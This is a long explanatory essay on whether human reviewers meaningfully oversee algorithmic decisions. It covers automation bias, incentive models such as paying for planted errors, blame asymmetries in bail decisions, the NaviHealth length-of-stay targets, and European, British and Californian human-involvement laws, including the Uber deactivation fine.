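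Recruiters with better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with worse AI. The recruiters with worse AI spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they went along. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Inattention explains only part of this effect, which came mainly from experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but they also departed from the perfect AI's advice, which could only make their answers worse.

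Dell'Acqua's model shows why a sensible reviewer might stop checking. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, and checking always finds it but takes effort that offsets 0.1 of that value, leaving 0.9. She checks when the AI has an 85% chance of being right, but accepts the answer of a better AI with a 92% chance. The better AI therefore lowers the accuracy of the final decision from 100% to 92%. Real checking doesn't always find the right answer, so the example exaggerates the effect, but Dell'Acqua notes that the tension remains without that assumption.

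The reviewer's decision not to check was reasonable, since the effort of checking (0.1) exceeded the expected loss it would have avoided (0.08). Her decision becomes a problem when an error harms the agency or a claimant more than it harms her. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better decisions by giving its staff worse AI. That seems a wasteful way to keep reviewers attentive, and the firm could first try increasing what they gain from checking.

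Reviewers' attention can drop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI and then decide how carefully to check the result. She chooses the option worth more to her, so a slight improvement in the AI can move her from doing every task herself to delegating all of them, perhaps without any checking. This can happen even if she is unbiased and judges the AI correctly. A manager who expects scrutiny to decline gradually may get no warning.

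Reviewers may also become less attentive if they lose skill. Dell'Acqua cites research suggesting that people who delegate too much do lose skill, and someone who finds errors harder to spot has less reason to look for them. An agency could have reviewers decide some claims before they see the score. This could preserve the unaided judgement that helped Allegheny County's hotline workers, and would show the agency whether that judgement was getting worse.

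### An experiment with admissions officers

Experts don't always follow a score. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, a selective American university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 with each application. Lee and colleagues built two similarly accurate models, one trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. They randomly chose which model's score the officers would see for each of 19,545 applicants.

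The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Officers saw only one score and had no sign that the other model disagreed. The researchers could measure how much an arbitrary choice of model affected admission by comparing applicants whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one. This did not require deliberately giving anyone a score from an inferior model.

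Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent effect among high-scoring applicants, or where the models disagreed by several points. They say the results rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores got in, though, so showing the higher score could have raised an applicant's chance by a quarter, from 4% to 5%, without the experiment detecting it.

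The experiment doesn't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. If they ignored the scores, they kept their independence, but the university gained little from its software.

The university had made it easy for officers to disagree with the score by presenting it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and by not using it to admit or reject anyone automatically. The officers were also experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read. Lee and colleagues didn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which mattered. One plausible difference from Claude Code's permission requests is that the officers had to evaluate each applicant anyway, while a user can approve a command without evaluating it.

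### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Paying reviewers for correct decisions can make checking worthwhile, but Bastani and Cachon (2025) found that this becomes extremely expensive as software improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to a much wider range of payment schemes.

Suppose a reviewer checks software that is wrong with probability *p*. She chooses an effort, *e*, between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of catching an error. She values the time and tiredness this takes at *e*²/2 pounds per case, or 50 pence at full effort. Her employer can't observe her effort but pays her *R* pounds for each case that ends up right.

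A case ends up wrong only if the software makes an error and she misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *e*). She therefore chooses *e* to maximise

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate *Rp* and her cost at the rate *e*. She stops when the two are equal, at

*e* = *Rp*.

To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

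| Software's error rate | Reward per correct case | Average pay per case | Errors prevented per 1,000 cases | Pay per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | 50 | £95 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | 5 | £9,950 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | 0.5 | £999,500 |

Reviewers earn nearly all of this money from cases the software got right. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything without looking earns an average of £49.50 a case, only 25p less than one who catches half the errors.

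Yin and colleagues prove that an employer can't avoid the problem by using a more complicated payment scheme if payments depend only on which outputs are correct and can't be negative. For a complicated scheme, such as a prize for a near-perfect month, the minimum payment they can prove necessary grows more slowly than in the table, but it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

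Random spot checks don't help. An employer that checks one case in 20 and pays only for correct answers among those has less checking to do, but at an error rate of 1% it must offer a reward of £1,000 to get the same effort. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't help either, because reviewers who all copy the same software's answers will nearly always agree.

### Planting errors

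The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to pay reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted. With probability ρ, the system shows the reviewer a wrong output on a case to which the employer already knows the answer. She gets a bonus, *b*, if she corrects it. Because she can't tell which cases are tests, she chooses the same effort for all of them, and maximises

ρ*be* − *e*²/2.

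The solution is *e* = ρ*b*, which doesn't depend on the software's error rate. Planting errors in 5% of cases and paying £10 for each correction produces an effort of 0.5 whether the software is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. The bonuses average 25p per case, compared with £49.75 under the accuracy reward at an error rate of 1%.

That effort isn't always worth paying for. If each error does £1,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, and the software is wrong 1% of the time, an effort of 0.5 prevents about £5 of harm per case. Once the software makes fewer than one error in 2,000 cases, the bonuses cost more than the harm they prevent, even before counting wages. The agency should then pay for less attention or stop reviewing those cases.

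The swapped command in Anthropic's study was also a planted error, but the testers didn't know about it and so had no bonus to aim for. Yin and colleagues instead assume that reviewers know the test rate and the bonus. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated workers that follow the same formulas, so it remains uncertain how real reviewers would respond.

Tests work much less well if reviewers can recognise them. Suppose a reviewer can spot 80% of them at a glance because the planted errors are clumsy. She corrects those without effort, and only the other 20% give her a reason to check ordinary cases, so her effort falls to 0.1. She still corrects 82% of the tests, so her employer thinks she catches about four errors in five when she catches one in ten.

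To make tests harder to recognise, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but the employer needs enough of them, and they include only errors that somebody noticed. An employer can also alter correct outputs, which is easier in bulk, or mix the two methods.

Planted errors can do more harm than they prevent if they reach real cases. Suppose an agency's reviewers check 1,500 recommendations a month from software that is wrong 1% of the time. If 5% of the cases contain planted errors and the reviewers catch half of all errors, they miss about 38 planted ones and catch about seven real ones. The agency therefore has to plant errors only in cases it has already settled, or make sure the system restores the right answer before the decision takes effect. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving the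 dangerous command did nothing.

The formula also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. With yes-or-no recommendations, a reviewer could correct every planted error by objecting to everything. She would earn 50p a case for no effort, twice what an attentive reviewer earns. The agency can prevent this by planting an equal number of recommendations it knows are right and deducting £10 from the bonus each time she overrides one. A reviewer who always objects, or never does, then earns nothing on average.

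Staying attentive is harder for some reviewers than for others, and the agency can't see how much harder. If it is twice as hard for a tired reviewer, the same bonus produces half the effort. The agency can eventually learn this from the tests, but a reviewer who handles 150 cases a month sees only seven or eight of them, so it takes about a year to estimate her detection rate to within ten percentage points. Offering larger bonuses to reviewers who catch few errors would also give them a reason to keep missing errors.

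Making it easier for reviewers to stay attentive may be better, for example by giving them smaller caseloads or showing the original documents beside the software's summary. In the model, halving the cost of attention raises effort from 0.5 to 1 with the same £10 bonus.

### Who takes the blame

The contracting paradox would disappear if an employer could fine reviewers. A £50 fine for each wrong output gives the same incentive as a £50 reward for each right one. If the error rate is 1% and a reviewer catches half the errors, the fines would average only 25p a case. Few people would accept a job on those terms, but blame can work like a fine.

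Blame rarely falls equally on all errors, however. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software has made the mistake herself, but if she wrongly agrees with it, she can blame the software. Suppose the blame for a wrong override is five times as bad for her as the blame for a wrong agreement. By the same threshold formula, it is in her interest to override only if she is at least 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, sure that the software is wrong. If the agency wants her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure, she will sometimes keep useful private information to herself.

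Even without an algorithm, judges deciding bail risk more blame for releasing a defendant than for detaining one. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is obvious, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Albright includes this imbalance in a model of how Kentucky's recommendation against money bail changed judges' decisions.

For example, suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct without money bail, and the judge would lose 10 points from the blame for it. Leniency then has an expected loss of 2 points. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, in which case the judge loses 3 points, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. If a recommendation to be lenient reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 points to 7, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4. The judge now chooses leniency, although her estimate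 of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

Kentucky's judges usually decided by phone and could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation still increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30–40%.

New information can't easily explain the change, because Albright estimates that judges already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. A judge would have known that these defendants were low-risk without being told, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. This fits the blame explanation, though some judges may have found it easier to accept a default than to give a reason.

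Kentucky's recommendation protected judges who took a risk that the legislature wanted them to take. A recommendation to detain can instead leave judges more exposed to criticism if they release the defendant. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

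Protection from blame doesn't ensure that people use their freedom fairly. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Albright that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Public scrutiny can also make reviewers agree with an algorithm more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, even though most bail judges in the researchers' earlier study had done worse than the algorithm. So more agreement with a good algorithm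 isn't enough to show that people are using it well.

An agency can include agreements as well as overrides in its blind rechecks, so that reviewers get as much blame for a wrong agreement as for a wrong override. It can also promise not to discipline anyone over the outcome of a single override if the reviewer recorded a checkable reason at the time.

### Targets that punish disagreement

Some employers have reportedly gone further and required staff to agree with the software to keep their jobs. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

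The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces an investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet. In one case, an algorithm predicted a 16.6-day stay for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress or get to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

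In 2022, NaviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length an algorithm projected, and in 2023 narrowed the target to 1%. This account comes from documents that STAT obtained, as described in a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

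STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, also reports the 1% target and the threat of dismissal. A court complaint against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), alleges that the company set such targets to limit employees' discretion to depart from the algorithm.

The company disputes this account. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company doesn't use it to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

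Even if all of that is true of the formal rules, a case manager whose job depends on matching the projection has little freedom to disagree with it. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. STAT describes the target as an overall one, so it may have applied to many patients together. For 50 patients with that projection, the margin would be 8.3 days. One patient who needed nine extra days would exceed it, giving the case manager a reason to send somebody else home early.

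Frankel's target for hiring managers also applies to an average, but the firm sets it by estimating how much the manager's information is worth. A 1% margin makes sense only if the people who follow a patient's recovery learn almost nothing that isn't already in the algorithm's data.

Such a target also distorts the evidence about whether the algorithm works. Past stays are already a poor measure of medical need, because some patients leave when they can't pay or their insurance is inadequate, as the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT in remarks quoted by Futurism. If staff keep stays within 1% of the projections, the following year's data will make the projections look almost perfect, even if many patients went home too soon. An insurer worried about needlessly long stays could instead have clinicians who haven't seen the projections examine a random sample of patients and judge when each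 is ready to leave.

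## Meeting the law's demand for human involvement

Several laws restrict organisations from leaving serious decisions to software alone, so courts and regulators have had to work out when the person who formally makes a decision really counts as the decision-maker. One example is a case manager who could lose her job for departing from a projection. Most of this law concerns one affected person at a time and hardly addresses the choice of a threshold, which can affect thousands of people at once.

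### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone credit or cutting off their income can qualify. The article allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decisions, that law must contain its own safeguards.

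Under European guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve", as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) notes in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and don't let an organisation escape the article by "fabricating human involvement".

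Splitting the work between two companies is a subtler way to avoid the requirement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

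The SCHUFA judgment applies Article 22 earlier in the pipeline. Similarly, the Dutch court in the SyRI case found that a risk report could affect someone before anyone acted on it. The SCHUFA judgment also makes a score's legal status depend on what its users do. If a vendor's customers begin to follow its score more closely, the vendor may start making decisions in the legal sense without changing its software.

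### Newer rules in Europe, Britain and California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

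These duties can apply even where a person formally makes the final decision, as a law-firm note in the National Law Review explains. An employer therefore can't avoid them by calling its software advisory. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems, which includes many used in recruitment and performance evaluation.

Britain relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the British version of Article 22 and allows most significant decisions to be fully automated. The limits are tighter for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that fully automates a significant decision must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision counts as fully automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can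 make regulations about what that phrase covers.

The British approach allows human review to come after the harm. Suppose the benefits agency uses only ordinary data and automatically refuses the 500 claims that score 0.70, of which 150 are valid. If reviewers who are wrong 15% of the time checked these claims before any refusal, they would wrongly refuse about 23 valid claimants. If they checked only on request, the result would depend on who knew to ask. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. If two in five of the valid claimants never asked, about 74 would stay refused. Clear notices should reduce that number, but all 150 would still have to wait for a correction.

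California has been more specific about what the person must do. The governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also get a written notice with contact details for a person who can explain more.

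Before the governor signed the bill, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called it the first such law in the United States. McNerney wrote the bill, so his office had an interest in saying so.

Under the Californian law, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer has to show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is useful because it gives employers a reason to record what their reviewers do. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of paying the penalty is below 10%, though a lawsuit could also bring punitive damages and legal fees.

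A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may check the output only against the data that produced it. If HMRC's staff had only reread the airline records, they would have confirmed the same false departures. Employers may use better evidence, such as work samples or witness interviews, but the law doesn't require them to.

### The missing threshold

None of the four human-involvement provisions specifies how an organisation should set its threshold, though they vary in how far they cover the other points where a person could be involved.

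| Place for a person | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | UK Act of 2025 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | No | No | No | No |
| Deciding referred cases | Yes, a meaningful human decision avoids the restriction | Partly, the person must be able to interpret the output | Yes, with meaningful involvement the decision isn't fully automated | Yes, before discipline or dismissal |
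| Overriding single decisions | Yes, as part of meaningful involvement | Yes | Yes, as part of meaningful involvement | Yes, the employer can't use output the reviewer rejects |
| Hearing appeals | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No | Yes, for fully automated significant decisions | Only a contact person and a description of the data |
| Stopping the system | No | Yes | No | No |

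An agency could therefore allocate risk very differently while meeting the same demand for human review. Suppose it automatically pays 1,000 claims that score 0.30. It then lowers its threshold to 0.20, so the software recommends refusing these claims and a person decides each one. If reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, the agency would stop 255 invalid claims and refuse 105 valid ones that it used to pay. The other 595 valid claimants would wait longer for their money. A person would have genuinely decided each claim, but the agency could have made this trade-off without outside approval.

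Other provisions can affect the threshold indirectly. The AI Act's article on risk management requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This at least requires someone to write down a standard before testing. But that standard needn't be the score at which an agency refuses a claim, and the provider may know little about how a refusal affects a claimant. Discrimination law can also make a threshold unlawful if it harms one group unfairly, but it doesn't determine how many errors everyone else should bear.

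The grading of British school exams in 2020 went wrong at this level. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise results based on schools' past performance, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Someone checking one student's result could have found an error in that student's record, but the choice of how much weight to give the school's history mattered more.

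### The fine for automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc. €824,990,000 for automated decisions about Uber's drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French data protection authority, cooperated in the case. The decision dates from 17 August, and the Dutch authority confirmed it on 21 August, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

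The case began with French drivers, who complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts without any human assessment. Accounts were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Drivers couldn't earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

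Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 leaves out the other years and every suspension for suspected fraud.

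The authority based the amount on the company's turnover. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%. The fine may still be reduced or overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, companies had overturned or were challenging nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

A reviewer could have made a difference in the fraud cases. Uber's systems suspended some drivers after concluding that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Someone who checked first might have found that a road was closed or that a passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy.

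A reviewer has less to discover when a driver is deactivated for low ratings. She might notice a run of malicious reviews, but if the ratings are genuine, the remaining question is how low an average rating should be before a driver loses their income. Uber could have had a conscientious reviewer apply the same cut-off, met the demand for human involvement and still deactivated many of the same drivers. Article 22 does not settle whether the cut-off was fair to them.

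In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even when a human could have made it. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

### Four checks on a review

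"Meaningful" human involvement is too vague a standard for someone designing a caseworker's job, but regulators and lawmakers have given enough detail to turn it into four checks on the reviewer's information, authority, time and independence. The checks show how a review works in practice, though a court could still find that a review that passes them isn't meaningful.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that reviewers should be able to consider all the relevant factors, including ones the algorithm doesn't use. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In the authority's examples, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address field is blank because the person's address is protected. A reviewer who can open the file or phone the claimant can correct either mistake. But the authority warns that asking people for more information can burden them,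 so reviewers need guidance about when to ask.

Reviewers need evidence about the case even when they have an explanation of the score. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine-learning advice. When the advice was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. The benefits agency can test whether reviewers have enough information by giving them settled cases in which the software's data lacked the decisive fact. If reviewers rarely find the fact, the agency should change what they can see or whom they can contact.

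Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be discouraged from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An agency should therefore look beyond its written policy and ask reviewers what happened after their last few overrides. It should also check whether they need permission to override the software but not to agree with it.

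The simplest check to quantify is whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and the agency refers 1,500 claims a month. The reviews would take 750 hours, so if each reviewer has 120 hours a month for casework, the agency needs at least seven reviewers. With only three, it can give each claim about 14 minutes. It would then have to refer fewer claims, hire more people or admit that most reviews will be incomplete. A manager can do this calculation before the system starts and later compare the result with the time reviewers actually spend.

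The remaining check is whether the reviewer forms her own view. In a report on AI published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have the permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

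Agreement rates are a tempting measure of independence. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. To interpret such a figure, one has to know how often two independent judges would agree anyway. If software is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right in a share *r*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree in

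*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

of cases. In the 0.70 band, the software recommends refusing every claim and is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time should agree with it on 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 64% of claims. If she agrees on 95%, she is probably following the recommendation. Even with perfect software, she would agree only 85% of the time if she judged each claim unaided.

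This is a warning sign rather than proof, because the same forged payslip can fool both the reviewer and the software, and good advice should change some of her decisions. The agency can learn more by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. Until it knows the answer, it can adopt the EDPS's suggestion to presume that the system is deciding by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations.

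Reviewers also need independence from their employer's interests, because someone who is independent of the software can still share the organisation's reasons for refusing people. The Dutch authority gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The pressure can be less explicit. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, the EU's Joint Research Centre found that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. They were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't.

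### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All four checks assume that a well-supported reviewer can do what the law expects. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, proposed laws and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk AI. Washington State allowed some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions had "meaningful human review".

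Green argues that the evidence doesn't support these policies, because most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies describe. The policies also make matters worse, because a government that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide by itself can adopt it with a human reviewer, who appears to solve the problem. Vendors and agencies can then use the tool while the public has a false sense of security.

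Human reviewers also give the agency someone to blame. If software gets 1% of 1,500 claims wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, seven or eight wrong decisions will still go out with a reviewer's name on them. The agency can treat each one as a lapse by a member of staff, although managers chose the software, the caseload and the information on the screen. This blame is misplaced because it falls on the people with the least power to reduce errors.

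When a human supervisor fails, the job may also have been badly designed. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction had impaired her response, but also that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. The EDPS recommends examining the alerts, procedures and workload after such failures, as well as the person in charge. For the benefits agency, that would mean asking why a reviewer missed an error before deciding whether to discipline her.

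Green's alternative has two stages. First, an agency must explain in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is a poor fit for the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with human review. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must show evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency must publish this justification and get democratic approval before using the system.

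This would bring public scrutiny to what the current rules cover least. An agency could be required to include in the justification its threshold, its cost ratio, the expected errors for each group, and the results of blind rechecks and tests with planted errors. Legislators could then object to 850 wrongful refusals before they happened. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has made a broadly similar recommendation, calling for prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee AI.

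However, a six-month wait for prior approval could cost the agency in the claims example nearly £8.5 million, because it loses £1.41 million a month more when people decide every claim than when it refers only the two middle bands to them. Approval also covers only the system the agency described. A change like HMRC's decision to move the payroll check would have to trigger a new review, and the approving body would need enough expertise to notice the change.

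The evidence on reviewers is mixed. Most of the bail judges did worse than an algorithm, but Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many of the errors a broken tool made. This supports Green's demand for evidence about each proposed form of oversight more than it supports a general conclusion that oversight fails. Green objects to governments treating human oversight as a remedy without checking that it works, but doesn't want to abolish it.

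### Why individual review still matters

A legislature can approve a system's expected errors without learning about any particular family. A family may have an unusual problem that the system's designers didn't anticipate. Individual review gives someone a chance to notice it while there is still time to act.

Green acknowledges the value of this flexibility and cites arguments that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, although a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

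The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes a related argument from dignity. In its example, a civil servant might once have assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home, but now both sides depend on an online form. A conversation lets the family explain something the form has no box for. It can also show them that someone has taken their situation seriously, which may matter to them even if the decision stays the same.

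This argument is weak if the reviewer has three minutes and no power to change the result, because the claimant then gets only the appearance of respect and, if anything, has more reason to feel deceived. Even a kind caseworker can't make up for a rule that should not exist, and the Dutch authority also warns that attention to the review process can distract people from asking whether the decision itself is unethical.

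Another reason to involve a person is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Crick points out that to contest a decision, someone may need to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge its role, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. A reviewer who can ask questions and reverse a refusal meets the last need better than a form that sends the same data through the same model. But the organisation still has to provide notice and reasons, because without them a right to challenge mainly helps people who already know how to use it.

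Promising everyone a human decision would add errors in the claims example, but the agency could limit the promise to people whom the software would otherwise refuse. Reviewing the 500 claims that score 0.70 reduces errors overall, so the agency can make fewer mistakes while giving a hearing to the people with most reason to want one. If the software improved until 95% of the claims it refused were invalid, the same reviews would add errors, and the agency would have to justify the reviews on grounds of dignity and contestability.

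### Making the whole firm accountable

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Their view doesn't remove any of the legal duties above.

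The idea suits financial systems that make decisions too quickly, or make too many, for anyone to check each one. In one version, the chief executives of American brokers certify their firms' trading controls every year. An executive who is accountable for the overall result has a reason to ask how the firm chose its limits, whether separate systems add up to more risk than anyone intended, and who can stop them. A reviewer who checks individual transactions usually wouldn't see any of these things.

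Holding executives accountable also reduces the temptation to blame a junior reviewer, provided that the executives actually face the consequences. But an executive who answers only for the firm's losses has little reason to worry about creditworthy people the software turned away, so regulators would need to make firms estimate and report wrongful refusals as well as bad loans.

The benefits agency could make one senior official responsible for its threshold, its risk limit, its reviewers' working conditions and the harm to claimants. Such an official at HMRC might have questioned moving the payroll check, and perhaps spared thousands of families a suspension. But HMRC would still have needed a caseworker to find out that one family had flown home to Dublin and driven north.
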